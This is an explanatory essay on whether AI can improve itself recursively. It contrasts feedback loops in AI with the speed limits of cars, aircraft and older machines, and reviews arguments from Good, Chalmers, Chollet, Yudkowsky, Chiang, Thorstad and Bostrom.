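# Whether AI Can Improve Itself Recursively, and How It Differs from Machines Such as Cars

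## What recursive improvement means, and why it is compared with cars

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help design more capable AI systems, which then help more with designing the next ones. The idea dates from the early 1960s. For decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists, because no AI system could do much research. AI companies now use their own models to help write the code for the next ones, and economists have begun to model what might follow. People still disagree about whether this will make AI progress speed up by itself, by how much, and where it would stop.

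Popular arguments about recursive improvement often compare AI with machines such as cars. Sceptics point out that cars became faster for some decades and then met limits, and they expect AI to do the same. The usual reply is that a faster car does not help its engineers design a still faster one, whereas designing an AI system is an intellectual task, and AI systems are getting better at intellectual tasks.

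The blog essay *Why Artificial Intelligence won't just be a bit smarter than humans* (2015) argues that AI will not settle into small refinements after passing the human level by a fair margin, as cars did after their early gains in speed, because "unlike cars, AIs will do their own engineering." Benz's first car ran at ten miles per hour in 1885, and a Benz racing car passed 140 a little over two decades later. After that, according to the essay, the industry mostly worked on refinements such as better cup holders.

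Other sceptics appeal to physical limits in general. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, notes that objects cannot exceed a certain speed through space and suspects that intelligence has a limit too. His evidence is chess, where programs quickly overtook the best humans but then improved more slowly, at a rating he puts somewhere over 3,500. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, lists the speed of light among the physical laws that would constrain any thinking machine. Walsh still expected machines to overtake human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

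The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The sceptic claims that improvement has a limit, and the reply is that better AI can be used to improve AI further. Both can be true, and the 2015 essay makes both claims, saying that AI systems will do their own engineering and that physics will still limit how far they can improve.

### Good's argument

The reply about design work is older than the comparison with cars. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) gave its classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper grew out of his talks in 1962 and 1963, and most later writers date it to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concludes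 that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good applies the word "unquestionably" only to the last step of his argument. He supposes that the machine exists, without claiming in this passage that anyone is certain to build it, and argues that it could improve on its own design. He then treats it as beyond question that the improvements would continue fast enough and long enough to count as an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit Good's implicit assumption that the process repeats, with a first system creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. Repetition alone does not determine how large each step is or how long it takes.

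In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and disagree with it. In their models, an explosion may not follow, either because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because some necessary input runs short. Good seems to have been sure of an explosion from the start. In an earlier piece, Good (1962) imagined a machine brought up to the level of "the baby Newton", taught how its makers had built it, and asked to design a larger and more economical one. There too he wrote that an explosive development, in that case of science, would "unquestionably" follow.

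### What people mean by the terms

Capability means how well an AI system performs intellectual tasks. It has no agreed unit, but two common measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Cunningham and colleagues use such measures but warn that both have flaws. The choice of measure affects whether progress appears to accelerate. Walsh points out that growth that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a claim that capability is "taking off" means little without a stated measure.

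In a feedback loop, what a system produces is later used to improve it. A ceiling is a level that capability cannot pass, and headroom is the distance between the present level and the ceiling. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The inputs must stay fixed because adding more of them can also speed up progress. If an AI company makes faster progress in a year when it doubled its staff and its stock of chips, the whole gain may come from the extra spending rather than from the feedback loop.

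An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI capability rises far faster than before because AI does the research. Some economists use the phrase more narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capability goes to infinity within a finite time, as it does in some equations. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. In his view, the equation must stop describing the world at some point before the date when capability would become infinite.

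The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collected terms from some sixty years of writing on the subject and found that most never caught on beyond the publication that introduced them. "Recursive self-improvement" did catch on, but it has no settled meaning. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that everyone applies the term to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. People disagree about how much feedback the term requires.

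The loosest definitions count any contribution AI makes to improving AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines the term as "when AI systems help train their successors", and METR lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use it for any feedback at all. Ord also chooses a very inclusive meaning, which covers cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

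Others use the term only for growth that accelerates. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, sets three conditions: models must be able to keep producing further models, each round must bring bigger improvements than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert does not expect all three to hold. He thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, even with models at the centre of AI development.

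The strictest definition requires full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, applies the term to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". Cunningham records that Clark described two versions in his own newsletter the same month. The "maximalist" version is an AI that autonomously designs its successors, and the "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in AI companies' productivity.

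People disagree even about what "self" means. A participant in the forum discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates a "hard" form, in which a system modifies itself, from an "easy" form, in which it builds a new system. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" group together very different ambitions, from a model revising its own answers to AI systems conducting AI research.

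Because of these differences, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years on the loose meaning but had not happened by June 2026 on Anthropic's. The loose meaning is more useful because it leaves the speed of progress and the role of humans open for separate study. Full automation and acceleration can also occur without each other. A fully automated laboratory might run out of new ideas, and progress might accelerate in one that still employs people.

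### Loop, strength and ceiling

The comparison with cars combines three separate questions: whether there is a feedback loop, how strong it is, and how much more improvement is possible. Answering one does little to answer the others.

Recursive improvement requires a loop in which each improvement helps produce the next. In an extract from his book *2062* on the Indian news site Scroll.in, Walsh gives the example of Deep Speech 2, a system that the Chinese company Baidu built to transcribe Mandarin. It became better at this than humans, but its skill did not improve the underlying learning algorithm, and it took just as long to learn the task as before. Human researchers made the improvements to the algorithm. Deep Speech 2 was like a fast car in this respect, because its performance did not help design its successor.

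Walsh added that nobody had yet built a self-improving machine, but that claim is now dated. Ord lists several cases in which AI has helped with AI research, so some feedback loop clearly exists. These cases include finding better optimisation methods for training neural networks, finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and writing code for new AI systems.

Cars also contribute indirectly to their own improvement. They carry engineers to work and parts to factories, which makes the next car a little easier to develop. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have some feedback effect, at least through the wider economy, and that a loose enough definition of recursive self-improvement would fit almost any technology in history. Since AI and cars both have a feedback loop, any deep difference between them must lie in how direct and how strong that loop is.

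Many sceptics also dispute how strong the loop would be. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* grants that AI will assist in its own development, but argues that improvements will become harder to find. A loop can also work and still change little. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account at one per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially because the interest earns interest, but the owner never experiences a wealth explosion.

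The table below shows three hypothetical loops, each starting from a capability of 100 on some agreed scale. In the fading loop, adapted from an example of Walsh's, the first cycle adds 50 and each later cycle adds half as much as the one before. In the steady loop, each cycle adds 20 per cent. In the accelerating loop, the first cycle adds 10 per cent and the percentage doubles each time, until capability reaches a ceiling of 1,000.

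| Trips around the loop | Fading loop | Steady loop | Accelerating loop, ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 110 |
| 2 | 175 | 144 | 132 |
| 3 | 188 | 173 | 185 |
| 4 | 194 | 207 | 333 |
| 5 | 197 | 249 | 865 |
| 6 | 198 | 299 | 1,000 |

The fading loop can improve itself forever and still never reach 200. As Walsh pointed out, an endless series of improvements can have a finite sum. After three trips, though, the fading loop is slightly ahead of the accelerating one, so anyone who looked only at the levels would pick the wrong winner. The percentage gains are more informative, at 50, 17 and 7 in the fading loop and 10, 20 and 40 in the accelerating one. The table counts trips but doesn't show whether each takes a week or two years.

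Cunningham and colleagues sort loops similarly, by what happens to the growth rate as the technology improves while outside inputs stay fixed. They express the combined strength of the feedback as a single number. If it is below one, the growth rate falls and progress fades. If it is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant. If it is above one, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. Fading in their sense is milder than in Walsh's example, because growth can keep slowing without ever stopping. They add that the number can change, so a loop may accelerate for a time and then fade.

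In the accelerating column, the ceiling has no visible effect for five trips and then ends the growth at once. A real ceiling would probably slow growth more gradually. Ord describes the usual pattern as an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential or faster at first, then levels off as some limiting factor slowly becomes stronger. He also notes that a ceiling does not rule out an explosion before growth reaches it. If capability levelled off only at many thousands of times its starting point, the years before that would look explosive to anyone living through them.

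How far away the limit is therefore matters more than the fact that it exists. The 2015 essay illustrates this with speeds. The speed of sound, about 770 miles per hour, is five and a half times the racing car's 140, while the speed of light, about 670 million miles per hour, is nearly five million times the car's speed. Either could serve as "the limit" in an argument about cars, and the essay's guess is that AI will pass the equivalent of the speed of sound but never exceed that of the speed of light. Howey, arguing from the sceptical side, also expects machines to end up at some multiple of the human level. Walsh, who is more guarded, sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to think that the limit must lie far beyond it.

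## How fast machines became, and what held them back

Car speeds rose very quickly for about forty years and much more slowly after that. How sharp the slowdown looks depends on which cars one counts. The land speed record is open to any crewed vehicle on wheels, including those with jet engines, while production-car records are limited to models on sale to the public. The table gives the record standing at the end of selected years, in kilometres per hour, with the official airspeed record for comparison.

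| End of year | Land speed record | Fastest production car | Official airspeed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 106 | 20 | – |
| 1920 | 205 | – | 313 |
| 1940 | 595 | – | 755 |
| 1950 | 634 | 201 | 1,080 |
| 1960 | 634 | 243 | 2,456 |
| 1970 | 1,015 | 281 | 3,332 |
| 1980 | 1,015 | 288 | 3,530 |
| 2000 | 1,228 | 405 | 3,530 |
| 2026 | 1,228 | 455 | 3,530 |

Benz's first car reached about 16 km/h in 1885. Electric cars set the first official speed records, in 1898 and 1899, and a steam car reached 205 km/h in 1906. Petrol engines, many of them built for aircraft, then took over, and John Cobb drove a petrol car at 634 km/h in 1947. The last car driven through its wheels to hold the outright record was Donald Campbell's Bluebird, which reached 649 km/h in 1964 with a gas turbine. Jet cars passed 960 km/h the following year. On 15 October 1997 Andy Green set the current record of 1,228 km/h,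 slightly faster than sound, in ThrustSSC, a ten-tonne vehicle with two Rolls-Royce jet engines.

Records for individual kinds of engine levelled off much earlier than the overall record. The fastest piston-engined car reached 722 km/h in 2018, only 14 per cent faster than Cobb 71 years earlier. In August 2026 the governing body of motor sport, the FIA (2026), confirmed a provisional record of 654 km/h for cars that burn hydrogen, 3 per cent above Cobb's speed.

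Aircraft followed a similar pattern. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, and the fastest one since then reached 855 in level flight, in 2017. Jets raised the official record from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,530 in 1976, when an American SR-71 Blackbird spy plane set the current record. The X-15 rocket plane, which competed in a different class, had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967.

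The top speed of production cars has risen slowly, from 200 km/h for the Jaguar XK120 in 1949 to 455 km/h for the SSC Tuatara in 2021, an average gain of about 1.1 per cent a year. According to Motor1's *Chinese EV Hits 312 MPH To Become The World's Fastest Production Car* (2026), the Yangwang U9 Xtreme, an electric car from the Chinese manufacturer BYD, reached 503 km/h in Abu Dhabi on 1 November 2026. The FIA and Guinness World Records both recognised the run. The table keeps the Tuatara's two-way average because the Yangwang ran in only one direction and may have had help from the wind.

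### Why a car's top speed stalls

A fast car uses most of its power to push air aside. The force of the air on the car is ½ρC_dAv², where ρ is the density of the air, A the frontal area of the car, C_d a number that depends on its shape, and v its speed. Speed enters twice because a faster car meets more air each second and also pushes each bit of that air harder. Power is force multiplied by speed, which brings in the speed a third time:

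P = ½ρC_dAv³

Suppose a car has a drag area (C_d times A) of 0.7 m² and the air density is 1.2 kg/m³. At 400 km/h, or 111 metres per second, the car needs about 0.58 megawatts (770 horsepower) to overcome air resistance. At 800 km/h it needs about 4.6 megawatts (6,200 horsepower), which is eight times as much power for twice the speed. If only air resistance limits the car, doubling its power raises its top speed by just 26 per cent.

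Production cars fit this rule well. The Tuatara has about eleven times the power of the 1949 Jaguar and is 2.3 times as fast, close to the cube root of eleven, which is 2.2. The match is partly luck, since the two cars differ in size and shape.

At the highest speeds, the rule overestimates how much speed extra power adds. New Atlas' *Yangwang U9 Xtreme dethrones Bugatti as the world's fastest production car* (2025) reports that the U9 Xtreme has twice the power of the Bugatti Chiron, whose fastest version reached 490 km/h in 2019. With the same drag area, doubling the power should have added well over 100 km/h, but the U9 Xtreme went less than 6 km/h faster on its first record run, in September 2025.

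Other limits had evidently taken over, including the tyres. At 500 km/h, the tread on a wheel with a 35-centimetre radius accelerates at about 5,600 times gravity, so each gram of rubber pulls outwards with the weight of more than five kilograms. This load grows with the square of the speed. BYD had special tyres made for the car. According to Motor1, crews swept and inspected the road beforehand because even scraps of wire could have damaged the tyres. Gallagher (2026), in *This Chinese hypercar just became the fastest in the world*, quotes BYD executive Stella Li as saying that at these speeds "every additional 1km/h is a huge effort".

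Grip also limits the speed of a car driven through its wheels. On dry tarmac, the tyres can push the car forward with a force no greater than roughly the weight pressing them down. At 800 km/h the car in the worked example would meet an air resistance of about 20,700 newtons. If it had a mass of two tonnes, it would weigh only 19,600 newtons, and its wheels would spin before it reached that speed. Designers can add wings that press the car down, but wings also add drag. Jet and rocket cars avoid the problem because their thrust does not pass through the wheels, which helps to explain why no other kind of car has held the outright record since the 1960s.

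Money, law and lack of demand limited the speed of ordinary cars well before tyres and grip did. The standard U9 sells in China for about $236,000 and can reach 375 km/h, according to New Atlas. The Xtreme is a third faster, but Gallagher expects it to cost around £3 million, more than ten times as much, and BYD plans to build only 30. A good car of 1949 could break the speed limit on most public roads. Few buyers have much use for a higher top speed, so manufacturers have competed on comfort, safety and fuel consumption. Something similar happened in air travel, where only two supersonic airliners, the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde, ever entered service, and both have long since retired.

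All these limits lie far below the speed of light, which no object can exceed. Light travels at about 1.08 billion km/h, some 880,000 times as fast as ThrustSSC. Even on the ground, speeds much higher than any car's are possible. In 2003 an uncrewed US Air Force rocket sled reached 10,326 km/h on a track, more than eight times ThrustSSC's speed. The fastest spacecraft, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, used the Sun's gravity to help it reach 692,000 km/h as it passed the Sun in 2024, and light is still about 1,560 times faster.

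Anyone who tried in 1900 to predict the future of cars from the speed of light would therefore have learned almost nothing useful. This weakens arguments on both sides of the debate about AI. A distant physical limit does not guarantee that AI will come close to it, because practical obstacles can stop a technology much earlier. But the obstacles that stopped cars were specific to cars. Computing has no equivalent of the cube law for air resistance, and its own limits, such as those on chips, need to be examined separately.

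### Forecasts that extended the curve

People in the mid-twentieth century had seen travel get faster all their lives, and some forecasters assumed this would continue. The American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine was among the boldest. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), an excerpt from his longer essay *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative*, he plotted the top speed of each means of travel against its date, beginning with a man on foot at 4 miles per hour in 30,000 BC. A horse reached about 30 miles per hour, a train reached 128 in 1905, and aircraft passed the speed of sound in 1947. Ballistic rockets then carried unmanned vehicles into orbit and beyond.

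Stine's points curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the percentage by which speed grew each year was rising. Such a curve can become vertical at a definite date, and his did so in 1982. He concluded that manned vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by then, or perhaps sooner, though he admitted that he had no idea how.

The speed of manned vehicles peaked thirteen years before his date. The crew of Apollo 10 returned to Earth at 39,897 km/h in May 1969, and no crew has come back faster. The Space Shuttle Columbia was travelling at about 28,200 km/h when it re-entered the atmosphere in November 1981.

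Others made milder versions of the same mistake. In 1973, the futurist F. M. Esfandiary predicted that by the late 1980s hypersonic planes would take passengers anywhere on Earth in under forty minutes, as the writer Damien Broderick (1997) recalls in a part of his book *The Spike* that he posted to a mailing list. Esfandiary's forecasts about faxes and satellite phones that year were much better.

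Cautious forecasts from those years were no more accurate. The introduction to Stine's essay lists several made just after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. I. M. Levitt, the director of a leading planetarium, expected a manned rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. *Look* magazine, which pooled the opinions of scientists, predicted the first manned satellite between 1970 and 1980. The Soviet Union put a man into orbit in 1961, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969. According to Stine, US Air Force officers had drawn the speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict, correctly, that something would reach orbital speed in late 1957. If so, the curve was accurate four years ahead, although its predictions for twenty years ahead were completely wrong.

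Broderick's explanation is that the curve joined the separate histories of four or five devices, and he doubts that the line between them ever meant anything. He compares the curve to progress in sprinting, where athletes keep breaking records but nobody concludes that someone will one day run a mile in a tenth of a second.

Stine knew that each device levels off at its own practical limit, but a new device had always taken over, and he expected another to do so in time. He assumed the curve would keep rising, and inferred from this that a major scientific breakthrough must be on its way. But the curve had risen because of past breakthroughs, and its rise did not guarantee another. He also set aside known physics, since Einstein had ruled out travel faster than light in 1905.

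Even near-light speed would have needed an enormous amount of energy. Broderick points out that this energy would have been available according to another of Stine's curves, which wrongly predicted that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. When Broderick (1996) asked him about these forecasts, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

Stine's curve for computing did much better. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, went through the list 35 years later and found that Stine had foreseen the exponential growth of computing power, although his dates were wrong. Stine thought that computers might have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970, based on an estimate of four billion for the brain, which Sullivan calls pure guesswork. Single chips now hold many times that number of transistors, though a transistor is much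 simpler than a brain cell. In 1961 the graphs of speed and computing both bent upwards, and a reader could not have told from their shape which one was about to stop.

The failure is therefore good evidence against trusting a curve far beyond its data without a reason to expect it to continue. It is much weaker evidence that AI progress will stall. AI forecasters who only extrapolate past progress are open to the same objection as Stine. Those who describe a working feedback loop have the kind of reason he lacked, although the loop may not be strong enough.

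In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written about 117 years after the first powered flights, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares then-current AI to early aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aeroplanes improved enormously in a century and changed the world, but no winged aircraft will ever reach the Moon, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. He expects that AI will likewise need a new invention to reach human-level intelligence, and thinks nobody can yet say how hard it will be to find.

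This is a pessimistic view of Stine's sequence of devices. Brooks admits that he held his belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards, and the analogy cannot show that present methods are like aeroplanes rather than early rockets. It also assumes that people alone will have to invent the next device. That was always true in transport, since a faster aeroplane did not help anyone think of the rocket, but an AI system might help researchers find the method that replaces it.

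### Feedback in older machines

That contrast is fair for aeroplanes and cars, but not for machines in general. The products of several older technologies were used to make more of the same products, in some cases quite directly.

The first practical steam engines, which Thomas Newcomen built from 1712, pumped water out of mines. Many of these were coal mines, and the engines burned coal, so better pumping meant more and cheaper fuel for engines. James Watt's improved engine needed a very accurate cylinder, which the ironmaster John Wilkinson could bore with a new machine. Wilkinson then used one of Watt's first engines to blow air into an iron furnace.

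A loop like this can be real and still add little. Economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength. Suppose, for illustration, that engines 1 per cent better make coal 0.2 per cent cheaper, that coal 1 per cent cheaper leads to 0.5 per cent more work on engines, and that 1 per cent more work yields 0.5 per cent more improvement each year. The strength of the loop is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. The strengths of several loops add up, and the total must exceed one before progress sustains its own acceleration. A loop with many links tends to be weak, because a small elasticity at any link shrinks the whole product.

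Machine tools have a much shorter loop. A lathe makes the screws and shafts of other lathes, and a toolmaker who measures and corrects the errors of an old machine can use it to build a more accurate one. That gain in accuracy then helps to make the next machine, so in this respect a lathe is more like AI than like a car. But a more accurate lathe doesn't help the toolmaker decide what to build, so the toolmaker still has to supply the design.

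Computers also do part of the design work. Engineers lay out and check new chips with software that runs on existing chips. Modern chips have billions of transistors, far too many to place by hand, so chip design would stop without computers. This loop may still be weak, because engineers could probably do most of the same work on computers several years old, only more slowly. If so, having computers at all matters far more to a design office than having the latest model, and computers have a low elasticity as an input even though they are indispensable.

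Cunningham and colleagues cite research that seems to support this. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the feedback from existing technology to new discoveries is well below one, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. Chip designers already had computers to help them, but any feedback through design software was not enough to keep the semiconductor industry from having to increase its research effort.

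Faster transport has indirectly helped to improve transport itself, because it spreads ideas. Faster ships, trains and planes let engineers, including some who worked on vehicles, meet and receive each other's drawings sooner. Brooks notes that mail was among the first goods to travel by air, with bank instructions and letters of credit following later. Most of this feedback loop has ended, because the telegraph, the telephone and the internet carry ideas at close to the speed of light, and a faster plane now does very little to spread them.

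The record attempt in Abu Dhabi illustrates how little cars contribute to their own design. Two runs on 31 October reached only 490 km/h, so the engineers worked overnight. According to Motor1, they changed the car's setup, including the rear wing, the suspension software, the tyre pressures and the way they warmed the battery before each run. The next day the car went 13 km/h faster. The test runs gave the engineers useful data, which could be called feedback, but the car's greater speed did not make them any better at using the data.

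Other machines also have feedback loops, so AI differs from them most clearly in how directly its loop works. Steam engines supplied fuel, lathes supplied accurate parts, and computers took over calculation and routine layout, but people still had to decide what to try next and make sense of the results. Those are intellectual tasks, and AI can take on some of them. What Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop has only two links, in which better algorithms produce a more capable AI and that AI helps to find better algorithms.

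Even so, the difference is mostly one of degree at present. Design software already did some of the engineers' thinking, and AI systems that write code under human direction do more of it. As long as people must do some essential part of the research, their number and working speed will limit progress, as they did for engines and chips. The difference would become one of kind if AI could do all of the research, including choosing what to work on, and cost no more than human researchers. Improvement would then no longer depend on the supply of human designers, as it has for every earlier machine. Self-improvement could still slow down, since the difficulty of finding further improvements might grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

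## The philosophical argument and its critics

Good did not expect self-improvement to slow down, but his argument takes only a few lines and leaves some of its assumptions unstated. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. AI systems will become as good as people at designing AI systems.
2. A more capable designer can make a more capable design.
3. The gain does not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.
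4. Nothing outside the loop stops the process early.

If all four claims are true, AI capability will rise far above the human level. Good did not state the last two, and most of the later debate is about them.

### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Each claim is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", his term for events or motives, such as a nuclear war or a ban on AI research, that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems.

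The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation has the same drawback, because adding detail only makes the simulation a more faithful copy of the same brain. Machine learning is more promising, since its users can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's AI systems are built with machine learning, so this step looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

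The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds another that is better by at least the same proportion, and so on. If each machine is 10 per cent more capable than its maker, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as capable as people.

The argument assumes that a more intelligent system is correspondingly better at designing its successor. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and he regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural threat to it. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

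Chalmers notes that the thesis needs to be true of only one type of AI, and only for as many generations as the argument requires. He also shows that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It works with any ability if having more of it makes a system better at building systems with still more of it. Programming skill is a plausible example. But if programming skill grew explosively, scientific or political skill would follow only if it depended closely enough on programming skill, and Chalmers leaves open whether it does.

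He distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series ends within four years. Physical limits would end the series early. The argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the last, which is a strong form of the third premise.

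### Surroundings and civilisation

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

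Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he says that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world or solve its outstanding problems.

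Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience but says the amount may be small. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. As for high IQs, all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people are a poor guide to how large differences in intelligence can be. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees.

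The comparison with chimpanzees is a good answer to anyone who thinks surroundings rule out much greater intelligence. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could produce as much experience as it needed. But researchers with a new idea for training AI have to test it on real chips, which takes time and money. AlphaGo Zero also did not design its successor.

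Chollet's second argument is that civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. He says science may be the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, and that its progress is linear even though researchers must train for longer and specialise more. Physics, for example, advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees about the recent record but blames it on human institutions and human brains, because every child has to learn from scratch and nobody can copy knowledge from one head to another. He also cites the exponential growth of the world economy against Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows by compounding. The example does refute that claim, but the economy grew partly by adding workers and machines, so its growth is weak evidence about a feedback loop whose outside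 inputs stay fixed.

Yudkowsky himself expects progress to speed up much less than the thinking or computing behind it. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, he guesses that progress might become only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. If they had computers a thousand times as fast but thought at their usual speed, he guesses that progress would be at most five times faster. These guesses imply that the elasticity of progress is about 0.57 for thinking speed and at most 0.23 for computer speed.

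In his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares Good's argument with St Anselm's proof of the existence of God. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can imagine, and reasoned that a God who did not exist would be less great than one who did. Critics answer that defining a being cannot make it exist.

The comparison is not quite fair to Good, who did not try to prove that the machine would exist. It is a stronger objection to his next step, because defining the machine as a better designer than any person does not guarantee that much better designs exist, or that the machine could find them quickly.

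Chiang also asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people, and answers that clever people cannot make themselves cleverer. He uses IQ for convenience, because believers in an explosion assume that a single number can describe intelligence. *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog essay that partly disagrees with him, accepts his view that self-improvement happens, in the essay's words, "at the level of human civilization as a whole".

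Engineers, however, can redesign an AI system and copy it once it is trained, which nobody can do with a human brain. A thousand copies of an AI researcher would resemble a research community more than a lone genius, so AI might supply some of the collective effort that Chiang thinks improvement needs. Yudkowsky adds that people combine their efforts badly. For example, Garry Kasparov once won a single chess game against thousands of opponents who coordinated online with the help of four masters. Chiang's argument is strong against the idea of one machine rewriting itself in isolation, but much weaker against a loop that includes many AI systems, their computers and the people who work with them.

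### Whether the gains shrink

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the two differed fairly little in their ability to design things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. A small difference in design ability can therefore lead to a large difference in what is designed.

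In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes this comparison. He argues that Turing worked when computing was new and many easy discoveries remained, so his success is weak evidence about later stages. He also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad also doubts that the gap in design ability was small.

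Chalmers had already admitted that the thesis was the crux. In 2012 a journal devoted a special issue to his paper, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he expressed mild disappointment that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott did object that ever smaller gains approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument specifies a minimum gain in every generation. It does, but someone still has to show that real AI systems would achieve that minimum each time.

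*Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states more simply what the third premise requires. It orders all possible improvements to an AI from most to least rewarding and divides them into batches that each double the quality of the AI's software. If an AI twice as good does research twice as fast, progress depends on how much harder each batch is than the one before.

Suppose an AI takes a year to double its speed for the first time. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the AI's extra speed exactly cancels the extra work, and every later doubling also takes a year. If each takes one and a half times as much work, the second doubling takes nine months, the third just under seven, and the whole series ends within four years. If each takes three times as much work, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Nobody can determine which of these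 is right by reasoning about the meaning of intelligence.

According to the LessWrong post, Chalmers's thesis is a claim about steady exponential growth, which may be quick or slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If intelligence doubled every two years, the same growth would take twenty years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for something faster in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad quotes Bostrom's formula:

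rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose that an AI does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I². Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

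Bostrom uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to argue that recalcitrance will fall. He supposes that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while human effort stayed roughly constant. If the same effort adds 100 units of capacity in one period and 200 in the next, each unit must have become easier to add.

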